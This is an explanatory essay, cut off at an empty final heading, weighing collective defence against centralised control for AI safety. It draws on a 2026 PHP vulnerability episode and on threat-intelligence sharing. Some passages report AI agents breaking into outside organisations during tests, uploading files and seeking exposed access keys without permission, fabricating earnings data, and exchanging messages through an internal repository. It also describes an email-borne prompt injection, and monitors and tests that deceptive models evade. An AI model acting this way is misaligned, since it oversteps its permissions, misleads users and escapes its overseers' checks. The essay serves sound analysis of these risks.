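# Can collective defence keep advanced AI safe? The cybersecurity analogy and its limits

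## What are collective defence and centralised control?

Collective defence is protection by many separate parties who each guard their own systems and share findings, fixes and warnings. Centralised control is protection by one authority, or a few, that decides who may build, hold or use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Internet security rests mostly on collective defence. No single body runs the internet, and it stays usable because software makers, hosting companies, researchers and administrators keep repairing their own parts and telling others what they find. Some AI leaders and researchers argue that advanced AI can stay safe in the same way, with many AI systems protecting their users. Critics answer that some authority must still decide who gets the most capable systems. Much of the vocabulary of this dispute comes from computer security, and an episode of October 2026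 illustrates most of it.

### The PHP repair of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that web servers use to put pages together. ABC News' *Urgent security fix issued for code* (2026) estimates that nearly 70% of websites use it, including those built with WordPress, which account for more than 40% of all sites. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two flaws that they each rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Either flaw could let someone without an account on a server run commands on it. According to PHP's advisory (2026), one flaw occurs when the software runs out of memory while setting up a request. The internal record of the request stays half filled in, and the clean-up routine may then treat it as valid. In the other, data from one request can outlive the memory that held it, and the same process may use that stale data when handling a later request.

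A flaw that someone can abuse in this way is a vulnerability. A working way to abuse it is an exploit, which may come years later. An outside audit found one of the PHP flaws in 2024, according to Greig (2026), *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Nobody then knew how to use the flaw to run code on a server, every possible fix risked breaking something else, and work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. In 2026 Calif, a security firm that was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, built a working exploit with the help of AI. It reported the exploit on 11 August to the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that pays several of the language's developers. OpenAI and another security firm, Wiz, then reported further ways in with the same root cause, according to Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, an interview with an engineer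 who worked on the response.

A patch is a change that removes a vulnerability. Ten weeks passed between Calif's report and the release of this patch, partly because it had to be delivered as well as written. The PHP project publishes source code, but most people get PHP from distributors, such as the makers of the Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat operating systems. The PHP team therefore sent these distributors the patch early and in confidence, so that they could have packages ready for the announcement. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP team did not know. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic on its way to many websites, prepared rules to block the known attacks.

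On the day, thousands of organisations had to protect themselves, and the PHP Foundation had no power to make them do it. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, described mass patching worldwide, but the process was untidy. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that operators were still trying to find out that day whether they had PHP and which supplier had the update. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline; Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had advised organisations to consider this for any system they could not fix at once. Most of the expected break-ins did not happen. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, gave much of the credit to the confidential preparation, but thought luck had helped too, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Many servers remained open to attack, and the security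 group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers first tried to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch, and that mass activity began shortly after its release. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the defender knows of it or has a patch. The PHP developers had known of the flaws for weeks, but for ordinary site owners they were zero-days during those four days because there was no patch to install. Amazon detected the early attempts and published what it had seen. Such information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave is called threat intelligence when defenders share it so that others can detect or block an attack.

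Sharing can also help attackers, who read the same announcements. A patch shows where the flaw was, and AI tools now let people turn it into an exploit much faster. The distributors had therefore agreed to hold back the PHP patch and release it at the same time. One of them, Chainguard, published repaired software more than six hours early, and the PHP Foundation complained that any attacker could study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it.

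An operator who could not update immediately still had options. The advisory listed settings that close particular routes of attack, such as turning off the feature that tracks the progress of file uploads, but warned that these measures "do not make an installation safe". Cloudflare offered its filter rules to all its customers, including those who pay nothing (Zorz, 2026, *PHP2Shell*), though the rules covered only attack routes that defenders already knew. Security engineers call layering such measures defence in depth. It is meant to ensure that no single failure is fatal, which works only if the layers have different gaps.

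### AI agents and open-weight models

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Developers turn it into an agent, an AI system that takes many actions by itself towards a goal, by giving it software tools. Rescorla (2026) describes how this works in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. A program wrapped around the model sends it the user's request and a list of the available tools, with a description of each. If the model's reply names a tool, the program runs it and returns the result to the model, usually without notifying the user. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer. In Rescorla's example, an assistant arranges a meeting by using one tool to look up when two colleagues are free and another to send the invitation. A tool can also let an agent run any command on the user's computer. An agent with such a tool could install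 the PHP patch across a company's servers, or search the internet for companies that had not installed it and attack them.

How people can respond to a badly behaved agent depends partly on where its model runs. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, adjusted during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret and lets customers use the model only on machines the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. The strongest models are closed. Rescorla counted the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi among the good open ones and estimated that the best Chinese models usually lag by six months to a year.

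The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, block replies, shut accounts and replace a faulty model for every customer at once. These controls don't work on copies of an open-weight model that run on other people's computers. If the developer finds a fault after releasing the weights, a corrected version may help the people who choose to adopt it, but the old copies remain, and an attacker has good reason to keep one.

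### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse occurs when a person directs an AI system to do harm. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A criminal who tells an agent to break into servers that still run an old version of PHP is misusing it. Suppose instead that a company asks an agent to test the company's own server, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server because something stored there would help it finish the test. Nobody asked for the break-in, and it is misalignment if the agent was pursuing an aim of its own.

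Some cases are harder to classify. Rescorla described an email written so that an agent summarising it will also send the user's correspondence to an outsider. This is misuse because a person planned the theft, even though the user meant no harm. Simple errors are a separate category. Developers cannot fully predict how a model will respond to a new input, and an agent that books a meeting on the wrong day has made a mistake without pursuing any unintended aim.

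The cybersecurity analogy treats both misuse and misalignment as "attackers". This is reasonable for the supplier in the example, because a patched server keeps out both a criminal's agent and a stray testing agent. Other defences do depend on the difference. Misuse involves a person, whom a developer can vet beforehand and a court can punish afterwards, and who may give up if the attack becomes too expensive. With a misaligned system, there is no such person to deter. The system may also already have access to what it attacks. A company that lets an agent install its patches has given that agent access to its servers, and a patch doesn't protect against an attacker who already has access. In a scheme that relies on AI systems as guards, misuse is mainly a danger from outside, while misalignment could arise in the guards themselves.

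### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is the ratio between the minimum resources a defender needs to stop an attack (*D*) and the resources the attacker puts into it (*A*), counting money, skilled labour and computing power on both sides. The balance favours defence when *D* is a small fraction of *A* and offence when *D* is many times *A*. The ratio alone does not determine who wins, because one side may have far more resources than the other. It also depends on whose work is counted in *D*. A single PHP patch can protect millions of servers, so the work of writing it is tiny per server, but each operator must still install it, and an attacker may need to find only one who has not. AI can reduce the resources needed for both attack and defence, but the balance shifts only if *D* and *A* fall in different proportions.

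### Degrees of centralised control

The mildest form of centralised control is trusted access, in which a developer gives its strongest security capabilities only to vetted defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) announced a plan of this kind, with tiers of access for qualifying users who work on cyberdefence. OpenAI reasoned that attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge and techniques, so removing that knowledge from its models would also deprive defenders of it. It did not expect vetting to be enough alone, and combined it with monitoring and with training its models to refuse clearly abusive requests. Each developer sets the rules only for its own models, so trusted access is centralised in a limited sense. It also cannot control who uses a model whose weights are already public.

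The PHP Foundation did something similar on a small scale when it chose who would receive the patch early. Its list stopped mattering on release day, when everyone could get the same code, but a developer can keep a list of trusted users indefinitely.

Under licensing, a public authority, rather than companies, would decide who may train or release models above some level of capability, much as regulators decide who may sell a medicine. It could attach conditions to a licence or withdraw it. For open-weight models it would have to act before publication, because published weights cannot be recalled. A single state-backed project would go further, since no other organisation would be allowed to build the most capable systems. Other people might still defend themselves with AI, but only with whatever the project chose to give them. A ban or a pause would prohibit everyone from building systems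 beyond a stated limit, permanently or until some condition is met, and an authority would have to find and stop those who tried.

A government could combine these measures, for example by licensing several developers and requiring each to run a trusted-access scheme. Trusted access restricts the use of an existing model, while a ban is meant to stop the model from being built. Many separate defenders could keep working under either, but each measure changes which tools they have and who decides that.

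### The two claims

People disagree about how much of this range collective defence makes unnecessary. The substitution claim is that if enough capable defenders guard their own systems and share what they learn, collective defence can replace centralised control, so no authority needs to decide who may build, hold or use the most capable AI. The weaker complement claim is that collective defence reduces risk but works only alongside some central control.

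Collective defence would help under either claim, so a success such as the PHP repair does not show which is right. Supporters of the substitution claim can point out that many independent firms and volunteers distributed the patch to the world's servers with nobody in command. Supporters of the complement claim can reply that the defenders had a head start, which came partly from AI services whose owners control who uses them. Choosing between the claims requires asking what would have happened without that control, for instance if attackers had held equally good tools in August.

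A person may also give different answers for different measures and dangers. They can consistently think that collective defence makes a single state project unnecessary and still want licences for developers. They can also rely on collective defence against criminals who exploit software flaws, but not against a misaligned system that already has the passwords.

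## What is the argument for relying on many defending AI systems?

The argument began as a reply to the idea that a single AI system might decide everyone's future. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a sudden takeoff, in which one system passes human ability before any rival, seizes control and pursues whatever goal its makers gave it. Safety would then depend on choosing the right goal. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann agreed with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff was more likely than a gradual one, but proposed a different remedy. They argued that people who know how to constrain such a system's goal could use the same knowledge to stop it from taking over. Those people could then give many such systems to different owners with different goals, so that none could dominate. The paper quotes a 2015 prediction by Sam Altman,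 a co-founder of OpenAI, that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors".

Later advocates have restated the idea in essays, interviews and an open letter, usually leaving some of the steps out. In full, it has six premises:

1. Capable AI will be widespread: many people and organisations will be able to run it.
2. Most AI systems will serve their users, rather than attackers or aims of their own.
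3. Defenders will have AI about as capable as the attackers' AI, and more resources to put behind it.
4. When one party discovers a flaw or a defence, everyone can benefit.
5. Damage will stay recoverable while defences catch up.
6. Central control brings a danger of its own, because it concentrates power.

Premises 1 to 5 concern whether many defenders could keep harm within bounds. Premise 6 is a reason to prefer them even if a central authority could do the job equally well.

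### Who will have capable AI

In an April discussion at OpenAI's forum, recorded in *Event Replay* (2026), Altman said that "classical" AI safety thinking assumed the world would contain very few AI systems and that aligning those few would be enough. He now expected many systems, and called this picture "more stable, but more complex". He did not explain why it was more stable, but presumably he meant that one system's failure would matter less if others could respond to it.

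He expected dangerous capabilities to spread because a model good at writing code is also good at finding flaws in it. Even if the leading companies prevented all abuse of their own models, he said, open models with the same skill would soon appear. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a similar point in August in *The Defender's Window* (2026), after OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He put the cyber capabilities of recent open-weight models only a few months behind those of the best models. Governments have had limited success in slowing the spread. When the United States barred exports of the best AI chips to China, the Chinese company Huawei responded by networking large numbers of weaker chips into competitive clusters, according to Nouri's *To defend against malicious AI* (2025).

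A few months can still be a large gap. OpenAI reported that its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges, practice exercises in breaking into computer systems, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Capable AI could therefore be widespread while a few developers held something much stronger. Computing power is another limit. Altman said in April that he did not expect the shortage ever to end, and that if computing power became very limited, the richest people and companies would bid up the price. Few could then afford to run a good model at the scale a serious defence may need, even if anyone could download one.

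### Why defenders might stay ahead

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a blunt version of the argument in a 2024 interview with TIME journalist Billy Perrigo. Perrigo asked what would happen if someone with an urge to dominate programmed that goal into an AI. "It's my good AI against your bad AI," LeCun replied. He said smarter, good systems would take down badly behaved ones, as police and armies do with people. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that the American police have a legal monopoly on force even though many Americans own very powerful weapons.

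That answer shows that police can operate among armed citizens, but police are a central authority, backed by courts and by laws on who may use force, so the comparison fits the complement claim better than the substitution claim. LeCun also needed a reason to expect the good systems to be smarter. Earlier in the interview he had said that people set an AI system's goals, that building in a goal of domination would be stupid, and that nobody would buy the result. This may be true of products that companies sell, but it doesn't cover a model that a criminal has altered or a system that acquires an unintended aim during training.

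In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak offered a more careful version of the argument that does include misalignment. He argues that the damage a misaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea, his example, might have ruled the world with its present weapons two hundred years ago but is now a poor and isolated state. As a simplification, he treats intelligence as a quantity of computing power that people can use for attack, defence or neutral activities such as business. AI makes each unit more effective for attackers and defenders alike. He argues that today's rough order can continue as long as defenders keep enough of an advantage.

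How much defence is enough depends on the offence-defence balance. Suppose attackers control 1% of the world's computing power. If stopping them takes ten times the resources they use, defenders must devote 10% of the total to defence, which is a large share but possible. If it takes a hundred times as much, defenders would need 100%, and only 99% is left. Barak offers no estimate of this ratio, but he argues that it cannot be infinite and that very large attacks may require disproportionately more resources than small ones. His model also shows that it is not enough for most AI systems to serve their users, because a system that does a company's accounts, though harmless, defends nobody unless its owner pays for defence.

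Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, said at the April event that he hoped defenders could together deter attacks by making them so expensive that few people would have an incentive to try. Deterrence applies more to misuse than to misalignment, where there is no person to deter.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather make targets harder to hurt than rely on finding every attacker. In passages quoted in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he describes this as choosing to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting down all the wolves. He wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. He was answering *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which superhuman AI may wipe out humanity by 2030, partly with biological weapons. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI could cover forests and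 fields with factories by then, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

Kokotajlo agreed that armour is preferable where it is feasible, but said societies rely on catching murderers because they cannot give everyone permanent body armour. He thought a well-prepared friendly rival could stop any particular attack, but doubted that such a rival would exist or be close enough behind the leader to matter. Buterin's example therefore assumes that the second-strongest system is aligned and free to act.

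### Shared fixes and the time to make them

Having many defenders helps most when they can share their work. Brockman asked AI developers, security companies and software maintainers to share checked findings and fixes, "so that one organization's discovery can strengthen the entire ecosystem". The PHP repair worked this way, though every operator still had to install the patch. Adrien Ecoffet, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested at the April event that developers extend the practice to AI itself. AI companies could report incidents to a common database, much as airlines report near misses as well as accidents, so that others learn about a risk and possible remedies.

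Brockman also expects AI to change the economics of security. OpenAI is training models to write more secure code than people can, and he wants to use their mathematical ability for formal verification, which means proving that a program has a stated property. Peterson and colleagues explained in 2017 that this matters for advanced AI because a proof that correctly rules out a kind of attack does so however intelligent the attacker is. Their best example was seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a security proof and had withstood a full-scale test attack. But the proof assumes that the hardware works as its designers described, so a hidden flaw in a chip could defeat it.

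The main obstacle in their account was adoption. Engineers had known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but trillions of dollars' worth of software already rested on insecure foundations. A security mechanism that reduced performance by even 3% was unlikely to spread. AI may make rewriting that software much cheaper, which would remove part of this obstacle.

Brockman's own test shows how little effort some repairs now take. He asked an OpenAI agent to examine his personal website, and within about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, including settings that would have let attackers forge emails from him. It then spent an hour fixing them. But this was a simple site with one owner, who could approve every change and would lose little if something broke. Altman's example in April was a power plant whose software nobody has understood for 20 years and nobody can patch, so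 a defender there may know about a flaw but be unable to remove it.

The "defender's window" is the time in which defenders can repair old weaknesses before attackers have equally capable tools. OpenAI tried to lengthen it by giving its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders at first. Altman said this advantage was temporary and would last only while OpenAI stayed at the frontier. So the window depends partly on a restriction, even if a company imposes it rather than a government. The substitution claim holds only if defenders can cope once the restriction stops working, or have enough of a lead without it.

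Advocates also draw on the history of earlier technologies. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) compared resilience to AI with the field of cybersecurity. Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs OpenAI, compared it with resilience to fire and electricity in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026). He writes that fires destroyed whole cities before societies developed hydrants, fire departments and building codes, and that early electrical systems killed workers and bystanders before engineers agreed on standards. Societies had time to learn from these disasters, but Zaremba notes that resilience to AI must develop in years, whereas resilience to electricity took decades. His examples also include central rules such as building codes, which protect neighbours only if someone enforces them.

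Altman extended the argument to biology. He expects that someone will eventually use a model to develop a pathogen, and wants the world to prepare detection systems and rapid treatments. The premise that damage stays recoverable is weaker for pathogens than for cyberattacks. A company can restore a server from a backup, but people may die before a treatment arrives.

### The danger of concentrated power

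The argument for going without central control, despite the risk, depends on central control being dangerous. Peterson and colleagues thought it was very dangerous. They compared the search for a perfectly benevolent AI with the old search for a perfect ruler. In their view, political philosophy advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and started asking whether there had to be a single ruler. They admired the framers of the US Constitution for trying to avoid tyranny instead of designing an ideal government, and for accepting slower decisions in exchange.

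The same reasoning applies to an authority with exclusive control of the most capable AI. It must be stronger than everyone it restrains, so if it makes a grave mistake, or the wrong people take it over, nobody else can correct it. Rulers today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Peterson and colleagues expect advanced AI to leave human skills with little or no economic value, and people who are no longer needed have much less to bargain with. A failure of the only authority could be permanent, whereas if there were many defenders, some might survive even a terrible failure and try something else.

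Buterin also argues that a powerful AI could subvert a top-down system of defence and use it to attack. If one authority can monitor everyone and shut down any rival, a misaligned system needs to capture only that authority. Building one dominant, supposedly aligned system to prevent a takeover could therefore make a takeover easier.

Buterin also thinks weak defence leads to central control. In *d/acc* (2025), he called for technologies that favour defence without "handing over more power to centralized authorities". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. He argued that liberal societies do best when defence is easy, and that when it is hard, the likely result is a period of general conflict that ends in rule by the strongest. His earlier essay, *My techno-optimism* (2023), argues that the pursuit of profit will not automatically produce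 the technologies that protect people.

Altman made the political version of the argument in August 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026), he warned that people who feel a need to protect the world from AI may want to trade "a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE took this as a reference to Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic and favours more regulation. Altman said he also worried about AI escaping human control, but feared that this worry could help a few people or companies take control of the technology.

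These are strong reasons against a single state project or a permanent monopoly on advanced AI. They are weaker reasons against licensing, under which several developers could continue and courts could review the regulator's decisions. They also apply to companies, because if governments stay out, the developers with the best models and the most computing power, including the one Altman runs, may become the concentrated power he fears. A person can also accept that concentrated power is dangerous without accepting the substitution claim. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that building one dominant AI is dangerous, but he wants international coordination to govern advanced AI. He thinks such an arrangement would be a hegemon only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one.

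### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations published a joint appeal, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* (2026). They warned that AI-enabled cyber attacks would become much more common within months, and proposed work for four groups:

- **Every organisation** should treat security as an urgent priority, fix its most dangerous weaknesses and check that the fixes work. Where an essential system cannot take a patch, it should add other protections.
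- **Security and technology companies** should test defences continuously against the best AI, make AI-powered tools usable for operators of critical infrastructure, and share threat intelligence.
- **Governments** should coordinate responses, pay for defence at services that lack money or staff, expand trusted access and impose costs on attackers.
- **Leading AI companies** should provide access to models, money, training and practical help. They should also make the identities of AI agents traceable and share what they learn about monitoring.

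The signatories wrote that the worldwide spread of cyber capabilities could be good because "no single company should control the future", which applies the premise about concentrated power to companies. But they also asked governments to speed up trusted access, so they wanted some control over who gets the strongest tools, at least for a time. They did not say who should decide which defenders to trust.

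Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) pointed out that the letter's signatories made no commitments and gave no deadlines or specific investments. They also proposed no limits on which models companies may build or release. The letter is about cyber attacks, and its signatories do not argue that collective defence solves misalignment. This gap is notable because Anthropic had recently revealed that one of its models broke into three outside organisations during a test, and Meta had reported something similar, as The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) recounted. A week after the letter, Altman told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody".

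Many of the letter's signatories, including AI developers, cloud providers and security companies such as CrowdStrike, sell what it recommends. In his essay, Brockman recommends OpenAI's coding agent, security plug-in and trusted-access scheme by name, though he adds that competitors offer alternatives and that the choice of tool matters less than getting one to defenders. A company that sells both capable models and protection against their misuse can profit from the spread of AI and from the fear of it. Perrigo noted that the openness LeCun defended had helped his employer, Meta, attract talent and put pressure on its rivals. Commercial interest can also favour control, since developers of closed models may gain from rules that hold back cheaper open-weight competitors.

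These interests do not make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to look for support elsewhere. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, supports part of the argument. CSIS says that AI could transform American cyber defence if defenders act and coordinate, but that it will not strengthen them automatically.

### What each claim requires

The two claims draw on the same premises but need them in different strengths.

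| Premise | Substitution claim | Complement claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable AI is widespread | Needs many independent defenders with capable AI | Can do without it, because a trusted-access scheme can supply selected defenders |
| 2. Most systems serve their users | Needs it, and needs the strongest systems to be aligned or containable by others | Needs it for the systems that guard others; central checks can help to find faulty ones |
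| 3. Defenders have comparable AI and more resources | Needs it without an authority restricting attackers | Can do without it at the start, because restrictions can give defenders a lead |
| 4. One discovery can protect all | Needs it, or another adequate defence, for every catastrophic danger | Needs it only for the dangers that it assigns to collective defence |
| 5. Damage stays recoverable | Needs it for every danger that defenders may fail to stop | Can do without it where central control prevents the worst cases |
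| 6. Central control concentrates power | Needs it to show why replacing central control is desirable | Can do without it, or accept it as a reason to keep control limited |

Fewer people make the substitution claim than talk of decentralisation suggests. LeCun came close when he relied on good AI to defeat bad AI. Peterson and colleagues also leaned towards it, but they presented options for discussion and made secure computing a precondition. To counter dangers from advanced nanotechnology, they proposed a network of automated systems that watch one another and together hold an "effective monopoly of force". They saw no simple answer to the risk that one party would strike before everyone had joined the network.

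Buterin wants defence to make central power less necessary, yet his proposals include some central control. According to ChainCatcher's (2025) summary of his January 2025 essay, he suggested legal liability for AI's developers, deployers and users, and a worldwide mechanism in industrial computing hardware that could cut available computing power by 90–99% in a "soft pause". Such a mechanism would need considerable coordination between governments or manufacturers.

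OpenAI's statements mostly support the complement claim. Altman said in April that resilience "doesn't get us off the hook" for aligning AI systems, and Zaremba still calls alignment critical, though only one part of the problem. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* (2026) recommends "controlled acceleration", meaning getting advanced tools to trusted defenders quickly while keeping safeguards, monitoring and the ability to intervene. Nouri supports the claim most explicitly, since he wants defensive AI to be a third pillar of American policy, beside export controls and developers' alignment work.

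## How does sharing threat intelligence work, and can AI developers do it?

The argument for collective defence holds only if everyone can benefit when one party discovers a flaw or a defence. Security firms and administrators have tried for decades to make this possible by exchanging warnings about attackers and keeping a common list of software flaws. The largest American AI developers signed their first agreement to do something similar for their models in March 2025.

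### From one attack to many detectors

Suppose a bank employee opens an email attachment containing malicious software. The bank's security team disconnects the computer and works out what happened. It looks for indicators of compromise, which are traces that other organisations' software can search for automatically. These might include the internet address that the malicious program contacted, the web domain in the email and the hash of the attached file. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. Every exact copy of the file has the same hash and other files almost never do, so the hash can be used to identify the file. The team also records the attackers' methods, such as how they moved from the first computer to the payment system.

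The bank puts this information into a standard format, often STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which has set fields for addresses, hashes and suspected groups. It sends the record to a national computer emergency response team or to an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where firms in one industry exchange warnings. Other banks load the indicators into their network monitoring systems. If one of their computers contacts the same address, the system blocks the connection or alerts an analyst.

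When sharing works, attackers can't easily reuse their equipment. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) quotes a CrowdStrike director who said that attackers detected on one machine must scrap all their offensive infrastructure. How much detection sets attackers back depends on what the defenders recognised. An attacker can rent a new internet address or alter a file in minutes, but learning a new way to break in takes much longer. Analysts rank these details by how hard they are to replace, in what they call the "pyramid of pain". According to the essay *What's wrong with Cyber Threat Intelligence*, most sharing covers the easily replaced details at the bottom of the pyramid, partly because complete descriptions of attackers' methods are hard to make machine-readable.

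### The public list of flaws

Defenders also need to know that they are talking about the same flaw. The CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known vulnerability its own number, so an administrator who reads a warning can look up the number, find the patch and search for servers that lack it. MITRE, an American nonprofit, has run the list since 1999, mostly with US government money, and authorises software makers and others to assign numbers. A decentralised system of defence therefore depends on one central service to identify flaws consistently. In April 2025 MITRE's contract came within a day of expiring before the government extended it.

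Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to decide when to publish a flaw. The finder tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a patch (90 days is a common limit) and then publishes the details. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz did this with the PHP flaws. A finder may publish sooner if keeping the flaw secret no longer protects anyone. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software, allows publication if, for example, there is credible evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw, or the maintainer cannot be reached or does not respond.

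### How much the warnings help

Companies that sell threat intelligence rarely let outsiders study it. Bouwman and colleagues got access because one of them became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors. Services like these cost about $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Between 2013 and 2018, the two vendors supplied 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators.

The researchers matched the vendors' different names for the same attackers and found 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track. If each vendor saw most of what a group did, their lists should have been similar. On average, only 2.8% of the internet addresses, 4.0% of the domains and 2.5% of the file hashes appeared on both lists. The highest overlap for any group was 21%. When both vendors listed an indicator, the second listed it an average of more than a month after the first, though this finding is based on only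 44 indicators. The researchers also compared the vendors' data with nearly 188,000 indicators from four free lists, and found that one vendor had three indicators in common with those lists and the other had ten.

Bouwman and colleagues saw only the topics that one customer had bought, and a low overlap does not mean that the indicators were wrong. Each vendor may have seen a real but small part of the attackers' activity. If so, pooling the data would help a great deal, but competing vendors have a commercial reason not to. The researchers also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid services, and these users worried less about missed attacks than about their analysts' time, since a person must check each false alarm. One team leader at an oil and gas company said that a network of firms in the same sector often had information earlier than the paid providers.

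An earlier comparison of public and commercial feeds, *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019), also found "significant limitations" in using such data for its stated purposes. The evidence for volunteer sharing is somewhat better. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) studied a large community that formed to fight online crime during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing systems had already detected 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The volunteers were therefore most useful against a new threat that existing systems still mostly missed.

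*Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined about six million records in the STIX format from ten public sources. More than 90% were web addresses or malware signatures, and fewer than one indicator in a thousand came with a rule for detecting the attack. Most of this data is near the bottom of the pyramid of pain. Measures of overlap, novelty and speed are indirect because they do not count the break-ins that warnings prevented.

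### The Conficker Working Group

The best-known joint operation against a single threat began in the winter of 2008–09. Its target was Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows machines by copying itself from one to another. One of the main ways it spread was through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Every day each infected machine generated a list of 250 web domains and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of them to send commands to the machines that reached it.

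Security researchers took the program apart and worked out the formula, so they could predict each day's list. Microsoft, security firms, universities and organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the domains before the author could use them. The author responded with a version that, from 1 April 2009, generated 50,000 names a day under more than a hundred domain endings. The group got registries around the world to block these too.

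This largely stopped the author from using web domains to control the machines. But the new version could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another, and in April 2009 the author used this to install programs that sent spam and sold fake antivirus software. The group never cleaned up most of the infected machines, which members considered their biggest failure in a later review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security.

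The working group was voluntary, but it needed people with authority over the domain name system. Each domain ending has one registry that can refuse to register a name, and ICANN, the body that coordinates the system, helped bring the registries together. The case therefore fits the complement claim better than the substitution claim. Defenders trying to stop an altered copy of an open-weight model from running on private computers would have no comparable body to ask for help.

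### What AI developers could share

If a customer uses a closed model to write malware, the developer can close the account and give other developers the email addresses, payment details and IP addresses linked to it. Sharing these details is close to ordinary threat intelligence, and it is useful because a banned customer can try a competitor. However, privacy law may limit what a company can pass on.

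Developers can also share jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a recipient can test its own model and adjust its filters. Developers can share evaluation results too. If one developer finds that its new model can build exploits unaided, others can expect the same of their next models and prepare, but they also learn how far ahead a competitor is.

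After an agent misbehaves, an incident report can describe what access the agent had, what it did and which safeguard failed. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe one such failure, in which models in separate training runs used an internal OpenAI software repository to exchange requests and answers. Any developer with a similar repository can check whether its own agents could do this. The fullest record of an incident is a trace, which contains the agent's messages and every use of a tool. A trace may also contain customers' data, and competitors could use it to learn how the model works.

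### Why a misaligned aim has no fingerprint

A file's fingerprint, or hash, can identify malware because every exact copy of the file contains the same harmful instructions. A model's weights file has a hash too, but it is the same whether the model is helping a customer or hiding a mistake, so blocking that hash would block the whole model. The tendency to hide mistakes comes from the same billions of numbers that produce the model's useful behaviour, and it may appear only in certain situations. A model's output is also partly random, so an identical request may produce the behaviour once and not again.

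An agent's actions may be no easier to recognise. If it goes beyond its task using a valid password and ordinary tools, its activity can look like normal work. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that when a model finds and uses access it should not have had, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish" (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Developers may still be able to retrain the model, but that gives other companies nothing to install. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour from its policy on CVE numbers and asks people to report them separately.

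One developer's findings may not help another detect the same problem in its own model. Developers use different data and training methods, so a test question that exposes deception in one model may get an honest answer from another model that deceives people in other situations. A monitor trained on the first model's traces may miss a model that words its plans differently. Publishing a test can also make it less useful, since later models may encounter it in training and learn to behave well whenever they recognise it.

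Some methods do recur. In the incidents that Fried and Sabin describe, OpenAI's models repeatedly uploaded files to public hosting services without permission. One model searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts and then fabricated the earnings data it had failed to find. Other developers can watch for these steps in any model. But programmers upload files and use access keys every day, so a detector for these steps will raise many false alarms. Someone has to investigate them, and the professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed were already short of analysts' time.

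### Channels for sharing in 2026

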